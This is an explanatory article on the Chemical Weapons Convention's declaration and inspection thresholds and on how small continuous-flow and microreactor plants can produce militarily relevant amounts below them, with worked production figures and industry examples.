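# Microreactors, flow chemistry and the tonnage thresholds of the Chemical Weapons Convention

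## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention decide which plants to declare and inspect?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force on 29 April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements it. The OPCW (2025) counted 193 member states in its annual report for 2024. Members had to declare and destroy any chemical weapons they held. By August 2025 they had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes they had declared, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025), an OPCW background paper for a UN conference. The United States finished last, in July 2023. Four states remain outside the treaty: Israel, which has signed it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan, which have not.

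The Convention also covers civilian chemical plants, because some chemicals with peaceful uses can also be used in weapons. States must report certain plants every year and let international inspectors into some of them. The criteria are mostly yearly thresholds, set in kilograms or tonnes. Since the early 2000s, the OPCW's scientific advisers and outside analysts have warned that small continuous-flow plants may be relevant to weapons even when they produce less than the thresholds. Laws on artificial intelligence that apply above a fixed amount of training computation face a related difficulty, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable systems with the same computation.

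Every member state has a seat in the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, and 41 at a time sit on the Executive Council. The Technical Secretariat, led by a Director-General, employs the inspectors. Each state has a National Authority that deals with the OPCW, and the state, not the companies, files the declarations.

Under the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the full text of the treaty, the Scientific Advisory Board consists of independent experts who help the Director-General advise member states on relevant science and technology. According to the OPCW's *Science Advice, Science Diplomacy and Science Communication* (2019), its 25 members serve in a personal capacity, not for their governments. The Director-General appoints them after consulting the member states, and can also set up temporary working groups on single subjects, such as the one on artificial intelligence that reported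 in March 2026. Roughly every five years the member states hold a Review Conference, which must take scientific developments into account, and the Board writes a report for it. The Board can only advise, and the member states decide whether to change the rules.

### Three lists, and a large class of plants outside them

An annex to the Convention lists chemicals, called scheduled chemicals, in three schedules ordered by risk and by civilian use.

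Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use that states have developed or used as weapons, or that pose a high risk for other reasons, such as a structure similar to a known agent's. It includes sarin and mustard gas. Schedule 2 covers toxic chemicals and their precursors (ingredients for making them) that pose a significant risk and that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals, such as phosgene, that have been used as weapons or could help to make them, but that industry may produce in bulk.

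Most of the chemical industry works with no chemicals from the three schedules. The Convention still covers a good part of it under the category "other chemical production facility", a plant site that makes unlisted organic chemicals (broadly, compounds of carbon) in amounts large enough that its government must declare it. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or only explosives are exempt, however large. The UK government (2016), in guidance on OPCW inspections, explains that the rest are included because their production capabilities are versatile. A site may have made only harmless chemicals last year, but its equipment could perhaps make something else. A stricter rule applies to unlisted chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements that recur among the agents on Schedule 1.

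### What the thresholds count

The treaty's Verification Annex sets a declaration threshold and an inspection threshold for each class of chemical. A state must report a plant whose yearly amount exceeds the first, and the OPCW may routinely inspect a plant whose yearly amount exceeds the second. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces the relevant parts as *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* and *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*. The figures for Schedule 3 come from the OPCW's text.

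| Chemicals | Activity that counts | Declaration threshold, per year | Inspection threshold, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | Production | 100 g per facility (ceiling 10 kg) | Same as for declaration |
| Schedule 1, at one facility for protective purposes | Production | Any amount (ceiling 10 kg) | Any amount |
| Schedule 1, at a state's "single small-scale facility" | Production | Any amount (national ceiling 1 tonne) | Any amount |
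| Schedule 2, toxic chemicals with a special mark | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| An unlisted organic chemical with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Production by synthesis | 30 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | 200 tonnes of one chemical at one plant |
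| All unlisted organic chemicals together | Production by synthesis | 200 tonnes per plant site | 200 tonnes per plant site |

The larger figures for Schedule 1 are limits. No state may hold more than one tonne of these chemicals in total at any time, or acquire more than one tonne in a year, and it may have them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The figures further down the table only trigger declaration and inspection. A company may make any amount of a Schedule 3 chemical for peaceful use, but above 30 tonnes its government must declare the plant, and above 200 tonnes inspectors may visit.

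The years that count also differ. A Schedule 2 plant comes under the rules if it passed the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years or expects to pass it in the next calendar year. A Schedule 3 plant comes under them if it passed the threshold in the previous year or expects to in the next. For unlisted chemicals, only the previous year counts, and the state has 90 days from the start of the new year to update its list. A plant that starts up in January and makes thousands of tonnes of unlisted chemicals therefore need not appear in any declaration until the end of March of the following year.

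With the partial exception of Schedule 1, the system covers a plant based on the amount it made or handled, or plans to, rather than the amount it could make. For example, a plant that could make 500 tonnes a year of an unlisted phosphorus compound but made only 20 last year does not have to be declared on account of that compound.

The Convention defines production capacity as the amount of a specific chemical that a facility could make in a year with the process it uses or plans to use, based on test runs or, if there are none, on design calculations. A Schedule 2 plant must be declared once its actual or planned activity passes a threshold. The state must then report the plant's capacity, and inspectors consider that figure, along with how easily the plant could be converted, when they judge how often to return. On capacity alone, the treaty excludes any facility that could make less than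 a tonne of a Schedule 1 chemical a year from its definition of a "chemical weapons production facility", the kind that states had to close and then destroy or convert, though any weapon made there would be just as illegal.

The rules for Schedule 1 chemicals are stricter about equipment. A state that plans a new declarable facility must send the OPCW a detailed technical description at least 180 days before work begins. The treaty also limits the size of the reaction vessels in the single small-scale facility.

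Two further rules complicate the table. First, states generally need not declare mixtures that contain a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical. Daoudi, Hart and colleagues (2012), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that states were using different rules to decide which mixtures counted, so the same plant might be declarable in one country but not in another. Second, every state reports national totals for each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical as well as individual plants. The United Kingdom applies no minimum amount to these totals, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025), so a small British producer can add to the national figure without its site being on the OPCW's list.

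### From the list to the factory gate

A declared plant is not necessarily inspected. Schedule 1 facilities come under systematic verification, with on-site inspection and monitoring instruments. A Schedule 2 plant above its inspection threshold gets an initial inspection, then further ones at a frequency that depends on the risk. Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice and may stay for up to 96 hours. They look at records, take samples and check that nobody has diverted the declared chemical.

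The OPCW selects Schedule 3 plants and other chemical production facilities for inspection at random, weighting the selection by geography and by what it knows about each site. The state gets at least 120 hours' notice, and the inspection lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Inspectors check in particular that the site holds no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals and, above all, that it is not making any. At other chemical production facilities, the host state may manage access to shield sensitive parts of the plant.

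Each country also has a yearly cap on these random inspections. The cap is three plus 5 per cent of the number of sites the country has declared in the two classes, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites can therefore receive at most eight inspections a year, and one with 340 or more can receive at most 20.

In 2024 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections: 11 at Schedule 1 facilities, 42 at Schedule 2 sites, 10 at Schedule 3 sites and 137 at other chemical production facilities. The other chemical production facilities accounted for more than two thirds of the inspections but only about half of the inspector days, roughly eight per inspection compared with 18 for Schedule 2. Inspections this short can hardly be thorough. Daoudi and colleagues describe inspections at plants that make no scheduled chemicals as partly a deterrent, which seems the fairest way to judge them,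 because a manager who might receive inspectors next year has a reason not to misuse the plant. This deterrent works only on plants that are eligible for inspection. The same study also found that Schedule 1 facilities received frequent inspections, although many of them posed only a moderate or small risk.

### Why the figures for ordinary industry are so high

The treaty does not explain why any particular threshold was chosen, but other clauses indicate what the drafters had to weigh. Member states pay for inspections through assessed contributions, and the Director-General must keep staff to the minimum necessary. Lowering a threshold would add sites, most of them making ordinary products, whose figures companies would have to compile, National Authorities collect and the OPCW check. Companies also have formulas and processes to protect. The treaty therefore requires the OPCW to use the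 least intrusive verification that is still effective, request only the information it needs and avoid hampering economic or technological development, and an annex covers confidential information. The treaty was most cautious about unlisted chemicals. Inspections at those sites could begin only in the fourth year after the treaty took effect, and the Conference could decide otherwise. The high thresholds seem to have been a concession needed to bring the wider industry into the system, though this is an inference from the surrounding clauses.

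### What applies at any quantity

The Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, not by these thresholds. Under its general-purpose criterion, a toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against toxic chemicals and law enforcement. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes, regardless of who made it or how. The schedules identify chemicals for verification and, in the treaty's words, "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

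A few grams of an unlisted poison made for an attack are a chemical weapon under the Convention, but ten thousand tonnes of phosgene at a plastics plant are not. The quantity must also fit the stated purpose, so a laboratory that says it holds a toxic chemical for research fails the test if it has far more than its research could use.

Below the thresholds, governments are mainly responsible for enforcing this rule. Each must make sure that people on its territory use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes, and must make violations a crime. Many were slow to do so. Daoudi and colleagues reported in 2012 that only 47 per cent of member states had laws covering all the key areas, and thought the true share was probably lower because states had reported on themselves.

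A member state that suspects another of violating the Convention can ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of any facility or location in that state's territory, declared or not. The inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its point of entry. It may protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, but it has no right to refuse the inspection. Only the Executive Council can stop it, by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours, if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope.

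In principle, challenge inspections close the gap beneath the thresholds, since a plant of any size can be challenged. But a state must already have grounds for suspicion and be willing to make the accusation formally. As of the OPCW's 2025 paper, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection, and the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections.

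## What are microreactors and flow plants, and how much can they make?

The Convention's thresholds are mostly based on how much a plant makes in a year, which depends on how the plant works as well as its size. Most producers of medicines and fine chemicals (pure compounds for specialised uses) work in batches. Operators fill a vessel with starting materials, stir until the reaction finishes, then empty and clean the vessel before the next batch. In continuous production, pumps feed starting materials into one end of a reactor while the product leaves the other end at the same rate, for days or months at a time.

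Neyt and Riley (2021), in *Application of reactor engineering concepts in continuous flow chemistry*, define flow chemistry as carrying out reactions in a continually flowing stream. Oil refineries run continuously, as do ammonia plants, which have used the Haber–Bosch process since 1913. Since about 2000, engineers have been shrinking the equipment for laboratories and drug makers. A flow reactor on this scale may be just a coil of tubing or a plate with fine channels. If the channels are about a millimetre wide or less, it is a microreactor.

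### Why narrow channels help

The main advantage comes from geometry. A tube of diameter *d* and length *L* has a wall area of π*dL* and a volume of π*d*²*L*/4. Dividing the first by the second cancels out the length:

surface-to-volume ratio = 4/*d*

A tube 1 mm wide therefore has 4,000 square metres of wall for every cubic metre of liquid inside it, which engineers write as 4,000 per metre. The ratio for a vessel 1 m wide is only 4 per metre.

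This matters because many reactions give off heat. The whole volume of liquid produces heat, but the heat can leave only through the wall, so a large vessel may produce heat faster than it can lose it. Most reactions speed up as they get hotter, which releases heat faster still and can make the reaction run away. In a narrow tube, the heat escapes almost as fast as it appears. *The History of Flow Chemistry at Eli Lilly and Company* (Johnson, Braden and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2008 case in which safety specialists at Lilly, a US drug company, forbade enlarging a batch reaction that might have run away. The company could safely make the material in a flow reactor instead.

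Narrow channels also speed up mixing, because the time a dissolved molecule takes to drift across a gap grows with the square of the distance. A small molecule in water crosses a tenth of a millimetre in roughly ten seconds but needs more than a day to cross a centimetre. Stirring a large vessel shortens these distances unevenly, and ingredients that meet in the wrong proportions can form unwanted by-products.

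Engineers describe this problem using the Damköhler number, which is the rate of the reaction divided by the rate at which fresh material reaches it. Bennett, Campbell and Abolhasani (2019), in *Role of continuous flow processes in green manufacturing of pharmaceuticals*, explain that a process works well when this number is far below 1, because the ingredients mix before they react. When it is far above 1, the ingredients react faster than they mix, and hot spots and side products form. Widening a reactor can raise the number from far below 1 to far above it.

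A flow reactor also holds little material at a time. The amount inside equals the flow rate multiplied by the time the liquid takes to pass through. If that time is one hour and the plant runs for 100 hours, the reactor never contains more than about 1 per cent of the material it processes, whereas a single large batch would contain all of it. An accident therefore releases less. Some processes form a hazardous intermediate, a compound that exists only partway through the synthesis, and a continuous plant can use it up as it forms instead of storing it. These advantages apply when comparing plants with the same output. Bennett and colleagues point out that a very large continuous plant can still contain a great deal of dangerous material.

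### Scaling up and numbering up

Geometry also makes it hard to move a reaction from the laboratory to the factory. A vessel ten times as wide and ten times as tall holds 1,000 times as much liquid but has only 100 times as much wall, so each litre has a tenth of the cooling surface. A reaction that worked in a flask may overheat or mix badly in a larger vessel, and engineers may have to rework it each time they scale up.

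Numbering up avoids this problem by running more copies of a proven small reactor in parallel. Every channel has the same width, cooling surface and mixing distance as the original, so the chemistry should behave as it did in the laboratory. Bennett and colleagues consider numbering up easier than turning a small batch experiment into a large continuous process.

A hundred channels running in parallel must each receive an equal share of the incoming liquid. If one partly blocks, liquid moves through it too slowly and through the others too fast. Separate pumps and sensors for each channel would prevent this but would require much more equipment. Very narrow tubes also hold very little liquid. A tube 1 mm wide would have to be nearly 1.3 km long to hold one litre.

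One compromise is to use the widest channel that still cools and mixes well enough. Lilly did this in the production runs described below, using tubing several millimetres wide. Its plants contained flow reactors but not, strictly speaking, microreactors, although some people use "microreactor" for small flow plants in general.

### From an hourly rate to a yearly total

A flow plant's yearly output is the product of three numbers:

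output per year = rate per line × operating hours × number of lines

Daly, Hardiman and colleagues, a group of industrial and academic chemists, most of them in Ireland, report in their 2026 review *Insights into Flow and Continuous Systems in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* that industrial flow units can run for more than 8,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, including in parallel. Yearly output depends on the operator's schedule as much as on the equipment. A line that makes 100 grams an hour would produce 800 kg in 8,000 hours, but only about 34 kg if it ran for two weeks. Five such lines would produce 4 tonnes in 8,000 hours.

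Bennett and colleagues sort flow reactors into three classes:

| Class | Channels | Typical output | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-scale | Tenths of a millimetre wide | Kilograms a year | Testing reactions; very high-value products such as drug substances |
| Milli-scale | 1–2 mm wide | Up to hundreds of kilograms a year | Fine and speciality chemicals |
| Macro-scale | More than 5 mm wide, or many small channels in parallel | Tonnes a year | Industrial production |

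These figures are orders of magnitude, and a manufacturer can move from one class to another by numbering up. Flow production can also be much larger. Johnson and colleagues report that Lilly used continuous reactions in the 1970s and 1980s for high-volume products, some of them made at more than 100 tonnes a year.

### A cancer drug made in fume hoods

Lilly also supplied one of the best-documented examples of small-scale production. *Kilogram-scale prexasertib monolactate monohydrate synthesis under continuous-flow CGMP conditions* (Cole, Groh and colleagues, 2017) describes how the company made 24 kg of prexasertib, a cancer drug candidate, to the quality standard for clinical trials. Prexasertib is so potent that its makers need high-containment equipment to protect their workers. The team ran eight continuous operations, including reactions, extraction, evaporation and crystallisation,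 in laboratory fume hoods, which are ventilated cabinets for handling harmful substances. The first flow reactor held only 0.49 per cent of the production material at any time.

The process made about 3 kg a day, so 24 kg is about eight days of production. At that rate, it would make one tonne in 8,000 hours, a small fraction of the Convention's 30-tonne declaration threshold for Schedule 3 chemicals. Cole and colleagues give the usual range for this style of manufacturing as 3 to 15 kg a day, or about 1 to 5 tonnes over 8,000 hours.

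The process was only partly continuous. Staff made the starting material for the continuous sequence in batches, and also carried out the final crystallisation, filtration and drying in batches. Johnson and colleagues explain that the site had only four fume hoods, so staff ran the continuous sequence in three sections and kept the dissolved product of one section in drums until they were ready for the next. Medical Xpress (2017) reported that the system needed a moderate amount of human intervention to keep running.

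Lilly was satisfied enough to build a €35 million facility for the same kind of work, with room to run at least three steps of a synthesis at once. It was ready in 2017 and made 204 kg of another cancer drug candidate at about 10 kg a day. Some of the reactors were cheap enough to throw away after use, so most of the money must have been spent on other parts of the facility.

### A medicine factory the size of a refrigerator

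In 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) presented a much smaller system funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It weighed about 100 kg and turned raw ingredients into finished liquid medicines. According to MIT News' *Pharmacy on demand*, in 24 hours it could make about 1,000 doses of any of four common drugs: the allergy medicine Benadryl, the local anaesthetic lidocaine, Valium and Prozac.

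A dose of these drugs contains only milligrams of active ingredient, so a day's output weighed tens of grams at most. The highest calculated capacity was 4,500 doses a day, for Benadryl. At 12.5 milligrams each, that is 56 grams a day, or about 19 kg over 8,000 hours. The system therefore produced far less than Lilly's, although it did more of the work in a single unit.

Operators could also switch from one drug to another within a few hours by swapping modules. But the researchers had developed all four processes beforehand, and many of the reactions had never been run in flow. The reaction stages reached steady operation in about an hour, while a complete production cycle took 12 to 48 hours, mostly because of purification. Allan Myerson, one of the project's leaders, told MIT News that the system was an emergency backup for drug manufacturing and was not meant to replace ordinary plants.

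### What limits a flow plant

Solids are the most persistent problem. Many reactions form crystals or sludge, which a stirrer can keep moving in a tank but which may block a narrow channel and stop the whole line. Hartman (2020), in *Flow chemistry remains an opportunity for chemists and chemical engineers*, calls clogging "an unending challenge with no perfect solution for all scenarios". Wider channels help in some cases, as Neyt and Riley note, but they cool and mix less well than narrow ones. Operators may also have little time to clear a blockage. Daly and colleagues describe a process whose engineers had worked out in advance that they would need to clear any blockage within 30 minutes. One occurred during production, and staff cleared it in 22 minutes.

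Leaks are another hazard. Liquid can escape at any joint, pump or valve, and numbering up adds more of each. The small amount of liquid inside a flow reactor limits the damage only if somebody notices the leak and stops the pumps. Otherwise, the pumps keep feeding the leak.

Flow plants also need a lot of preparation for their size. Staff at a batch plant can usually test the product of one step before they start the next, but in a continuous line a disturbance in the first step soon reaches the second. Developers must therefore work out how all the steps affect one another and how to start, pause and restart the line. Daly and colleagues write that, to satisfy drug regulators, developers usually build a smaller copy of the entire line and experiment on it, which takes a lot of time, labour and material. Computer models reduce the number of experiments but do not replace the copy.

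This work is specific to each product, but once chemists have found good conditions for one reaction, they can often apply them to similar ones, according to Neyt and Riley. Switching to other types of product can also be difficult for contract manufacturers, which make chemicals to order for other companies, because many of them have optimised their plants for particular customers, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board's Workshop on Trends in Chemical Production* (2017).

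The reactor may be a small part of the plant. Its output is usually a mixture of product, solvent, by-products and leftover ingredients, so a working plant also needs separators, filters and dryers, along with feed tanks, pumps, sensors and waste containers. The production line in Lilly's 2017 facility had more separation units than reactors. Using a smaller reactor does not by itself reduce the raw material needed per kilogram of product, and the plant still has to store its inputs and outputs.

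Separation has moved from batch to flow more slowly than the reactions have. Cole and colleagues observed in 2017 that many published examples of continuous drug production covered only the chemical reactions and used batch methods for the rest. *Continuous Distillation for Drug Substance Manufacturing* reports more than 40,000 distillation columns in industry, but finds that drug-substance manufacturers hardly use the technique, partly because their quantities are so small. Daly and colleagues add that even in otherwise continuous plants, the last step of collecting a dry powder typically resembles a batch process. Published figures for a reactor's size or hourly output can therefore make a complete plant seem smaller and simpler than it is.

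### How widely industry uses flow production

Makers of fuels and bulk chemicals have relied on continuous production for decades, but producers of medicines and fine chemicals have been slower to adopt it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has promoted continuous manufacturing for more than ten years. In May 2026, an FDA official said the agency had approved 17 drugs made this way (Eglovitch 2026, *FDA official*). The first was Orkambi, a cystic fibrosis medicine, in July 2015. The FDA also runs a programme that helps companies introduce new manufacturing methods, and 72 of its 191 acceptances had been for continuous technologies.

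Both figures probably overstate the use of flow chemistry. Van Arnum (2026), in *The State of the State*, still describes pharmaceuticals as a batch industry and explains that the FDA's category includes continuous tablet-making. The first technology to graduate from the programme to ordinary review, in 2021, was a way of pressing powder into tablets, which involves no chemical synthesis. Daly and colleagues, who focus on the production of drug substances, say that companies have invested heavily but have registered few continuous processes. They put this down partly to a lack of specific guidance from regulators, a gap that an international guideline has since addressed.

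Lilly disbanded its flow chemistry group after the 1980s and concentrated on better batch processes. In 2006 it set up a new team, at first for reactions that it could not or would not scale up in batch vessels, mainly for safety reasons. By the mid-2010s, Johnson and colleagues write, much of its portfolio was moving towards highly active ingredients with an expected demand of less than a tonne a year. Many drug companies had reactors of 4 cubic metres or more, often far too big for such products. A small flow plant suited these drugs better and took up little room. Daly and colleagues report that some industrial flow units reduce a plant's footprint by up to 90 per cent.

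If more new drugs are this potent, small plants should become more common even if batch production still accounts for most of the output by weight. Companies that already own suitable batch vessels have less reason to switch, especially for products they can make safely in them.

### What automated laboratories have added

Automation has done the most to speed up the search for a workable process. Machines can pass a series of tiny samples through a microreactor, change the conditions each time and analyse the results as they emerge. Bennett and colleagues describe one such system that tested more than 1,500 reactions relevant to medicines in a day, using only nanomoles of material for each. A day's tests would use only milligrams of chemicals, so the useful output is data about which reactions work.

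Other systems also make the product. Hartman describes a platform on which AI software plans a synthesis and recommends conditions, process development settles the details of the recipe and the choice of flow modules, and a robot then assembles the modules and runs the recipe. In production plants, sensors can track the product as it forms, so that operators or control software can correct the process before much material is wasted. *Continuous-Flow Synthesis of Antiepileptic Drugs*, a 2026 review, predicts that AI will also improve yields, maintenance and fault detection.

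Automation does not by itself increase a line's output. *Development of an Advanced Manufacturing Technology for Continuous Drug Substance Production* (Gregory, Kay and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated unit being built at Virginia Commonwealth University to make albuterol, an asthma medicine in short supply in the United States. The unit is designed to make about 2 grams an hour, or 16 kg in a year of 8,000 operating hours. The team expects minor modifications to raise the rate tenfold, which would bring the yearly total to about 160 kg.

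## Why can a yearly tonnage miss a small plant that matters?

The OPCW needs to know whether a plant could make chemical weapons and whether it is doing so, but both are hard to judge from its headquarters in The Hague. What a plant could make depends on its equipment, its staff and how quickly they could switch products, and someone would have to assess these at each site. Yearly tonnage is a single number that companies already record, so the treaty uses it as a proxy for the ability to make weapons.

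The negotiators knew that how much a plant produced did not show what it was able to make. According to the US government commentary *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, some countries wanted routine verification of every plant that could make chemicals for weapons, because this would deter secret production. Others wanted to leave out plants that made no scheduled chemicals, because they feared for their industries and expected such plants to be hard to identify. As a compromise, states would declare only the most significant of these plants, which the treaty identifies mainly by how much they made in the previous year.

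### When output is a good guide to ability

Yearly tonnage is a workable proxy for the ability to make chemical weapons as long as that ability comes with large plants. This was mostly true of the state weapons programmes of the twentieth century. A country that wanted thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons needed large factories to make them, so inspectors who ignored small producers missed little.

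Yearly tonnage is a poor guide when a small plant is unusually capable. A plant can have the special equipment and trained people needed to handle very toxic material safely, yet make very little. A plant that changes products every few weeks may make something quite different next year from what it made last year. And if a few kilograms of a product have a large effect, its weight is a poor measure of its importance. Some plants have all three features.

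Even among the plants that states declare, risk does not always follow tonnage. According to Daoudi and colleagues, the OPCW's Technical Secretariat estimated that about 10 per cent of the plants making unlisted organic chemicals posed a relatively high risk. The Secretariat judged risk by technical features, such as the ability to make many products, and by how closely a plant's chemistry resembled that of past weapons programmes. In the OPCW's *Verification* (2015), a working group of the Scientific Advisory Board also considered highly flexible plants more relevant to the Convention than others. It considered makers of soap, urea and methanol the least relevant, although some of them are enormous.

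The tonnage thresholds cover many plants that hardly matter. It is harder to find out how many important plants they miss, because the OPCW receives no declarations about those plants.

### A line that makes 3 kg a day

Suppose a company makes 3 kg of a medicine a day, the rate of Lilly's prexasertib line, for 300 days a year. Its yearly output is 0.9 tonnes, or 0.45 per cent of the 200-tonne threshold for unlisted organic chemicals. A site would need 223 such lines to exceed the threshold.

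The result would be very different if the 900 kg consisted of a scheduled chemical:

| What the 900 kg consists of | Declaration threshold, per year | 900 kg compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemical, for research or medicine | 100 g | 9,000 times as much, and 90 times the legal ceiling |
| Schedule 2 toxic chemical with a special mark | 1 kg | 900 times as much |
| Other Schedule 2 toxic chemical | 100 kg | 9 times as much |
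| Schedule 2 precursor | 1 tonne | 90 per cent |
| Schedule 3 chemical | 30 tonnes | 3 per cent |
| Unlisted chemical with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 3 per cent |
| Other unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 0.45 per cent |

The thresholds for Schedule 1 chemicals and for the toxic chemicals on Schedule 2 are low enough to cover even a very small production line. A plant making Schedule 2 precursors or Schedule 3 chemicals could fall below the thresholds for those chemicals, but states also report national totals for them, which gives the OPCW a second, rougher check. The Convention requires no national total for unlisted chemicals, so the gap in coverage is widest for them.

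An unlisted chemical can still be dangerous. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2018), every chemical then on Schedule 1 had been public knowledge for more than 35 years, and the schedules omitted other highly toxic chemicals that could become weapons. Member states added some nerve agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, but updates to the list will always lag behind developments in chemistry.

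The low thresholds also do not cover unused capability, so a line that could make a scheduled chemical but makes only 0.9 tonnes of medicine a year does not count.

Even when a plant exceeds the thresholds, the OPCW learns more about its output than its capacity. Schedule 2 plants must report their production capacity, but Schedule 3 plants and other chemical production facilities need not. For other chemical production facilities, a state reports the site's name, owner, location and main activities, the approximate number of plants and a rough range for output. The lowest range for a site's total output of unlisted chemicals is under 1,000 tonnes.

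According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the OPCW does not routinely inspect small producers of Schedule 2 chemicals because checking small amounts is impractical and small amounts pose less risk. The practical objection is still sound, and would become stronger if there were more small plants. The claim about risk relies on tonnage as a proxy for risk, and it becomes less convincing as products become more potent.

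### High-containment drug plants

Plants that make highly active pharmaceutical ingredients, very potent drug substances such as prexasertib, are the closest practical example of the gap. According to the OPCW's 2018 report, these high-containment plants can resemble Schedule 1 facilities but may make too little to reach the declaration threshold for unlisted organic chemicals. The two can look alike because both must contain small quantities of very toxic material.

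The report also describes antibody-drug conjugates, cancer medicines in which an antibody carries a cell-killing toxin to a tumour. Companies make them under high containment in batches of up to 3 kg. Their output was below the declaration thresholds in 2018 because they were matching demand in a market that values quality over quantity. According to the report, output could grow through larger batches and equipment, but medicine tailored to individual patients may also lead companies to make small batches of many different products. Those companies would need more flexible plants and might make very little of each product.

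The resemblance has limits. Containment protects workers, but a plant would still need a workable process, the necessary ingredients and people who know how to use them. Moving a new product into a plant can also take a lot of development work, even for a company that can work openly. Drug regulators also visit many of these plants, though to check the quality of medicines, not to look for weapons.

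The gap is narrower still because some small plants share a site with larger ones. The 200-tonne threshold applies to a plant site's total output of unlisted organic chemicals, so a high-containment building at a large pharmaceutical complex may well be on a site that is declared because of what other plants there make. A small company with its own site is much more likely to avoid declaration. Nobody seems to have published a count of such sites, so it is hard to say whether the gap involves dozens of plants or thousands.

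### A rule about equipment

The treaty limits both the equipment and the output of a state's single small-scale facility for Schedule 1 chemicals. Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, no reaction vessel may be larger than 100 litres, and all the vessels larger than 5 litres may total no more than 500 litres. The production lines must not be configured for continuous operation.

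According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, these limits restrict the facility's capacity so that a state would find it difficult in practice to use it for significant forbidden production. Inspectors can check the vessels by looking at the plant, which they do on their initial visit, whereas checking a yearly tonnage depends heavily on records.

Vessel size is a sensible measure of capacity for batch production, because a batch cannot be larger than the vessel that holds it. A continuous reactor can process far more than its own volume:

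volume processed per year = reactor volume × operating hours ÷ hours each portion spends in the reactor

If liquid takes an hour to pass through a flow reactor that runs for 8,000 hours a year, the reactor processes 8,000 times its own volume in that year. A batch vessel that staff fill once a day for 300 days processes 300 times its volume. Per litre of capacity, the flow reactor handles about 27 times as much. A limit in litres would therefore let a continuous line process far more than a batch vessel, which is presumably why the drafters added the ban on continuous operation.

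The rule suggests that the drafters understood the weakness of counting output alone. For the most dangerous chemicals, they limited a plant's capacity as well as its output. But they defined the capacity limit for batch vessels and excluded continuous lines altogether, so the treaty offers no way to measure the capacity of a small continuous plant. They had little reason to devise one, because continuous plants were usually big at the time. Even in 2018, the OPCW described continuous systems for industrial-scale production as typically large and optimised for one product. That description does not fit small flow plants that can switch between products.

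The rule covers only one facility per state. Other facilities that make Schedule 1 chemicals have limits on quantity but not on vessel size, and plants that make unlisted chemicals have neither limit. The drafters knowingly accepted some gaps in inspection. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year are not routinely inspected because checks at that scale would be unfeasible, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

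### Honest firms and covert producers

Whether a different threshold would help depends on who owns the small plant.

An honest firm may legally run a highly capable plant for decades without appearing in a declaration. Its government may know the plant well, but the OPCW may not know that it exists and cannot select it for a routine inspection. This could become a problem later if, for example, the plant changed hands or a government decided to use it for weapons. Inspectors would then have no earlier visit to compare with what they found. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site notes that declarations also help states identify plants for challenge inspections, and that help is lost when a plant is undeclared. A lower threshold, or one based on something other than weight, would bring such a firm into the system, because an honest firm would comply.

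Some honest firms are missing from declarations for reasons unrelated to size. The OPCW's 2015 working group found that governments interpreted the rules differently for plants that make mixtures of unlisted organic chemicals or use biological processes, so some states had not declared certain types of plant. Changing the thresholds would not settle this disagreement, which is about what counts towards them. The group thought all such plants above the thresholds should be declared unless an exemption applied.

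Lowering the declaration threshold from 200 tonnes to one, or even to zero, would not make a covert producer declare its work. Anyone making a chemical weapon is already breaking the Convention and would leave the declaration blank or falsify it. Finding such a producer depends on intelligence agencies, police and challenge inspections. Daoudi and colleagues regard improvised production by terrorists or criminals as more a matter for domestic law enforcement than for international inspectors.

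Routine declarations and inspections can still hinder a covert producer. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996) describes the industry rules as a way to allow legitimate production while guarding against clandestine weapons production. In a speech recorded in the Congressional Record (1997), a US senator who supported the treaty cited intelligence officials who expected routine inspections to make illicit work at declared plants harder and more expensive. A government that wants to cheat must then risk using a plant that inspectors may visit, or find one that they won't. Extending declarations and inspections to more of the small plants capable of such work would leave it fewer to choose from, but would not stop it from building its own. The same senator conceded that a determined country could probably hide a small programme.

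### How much is "militarily significant"?

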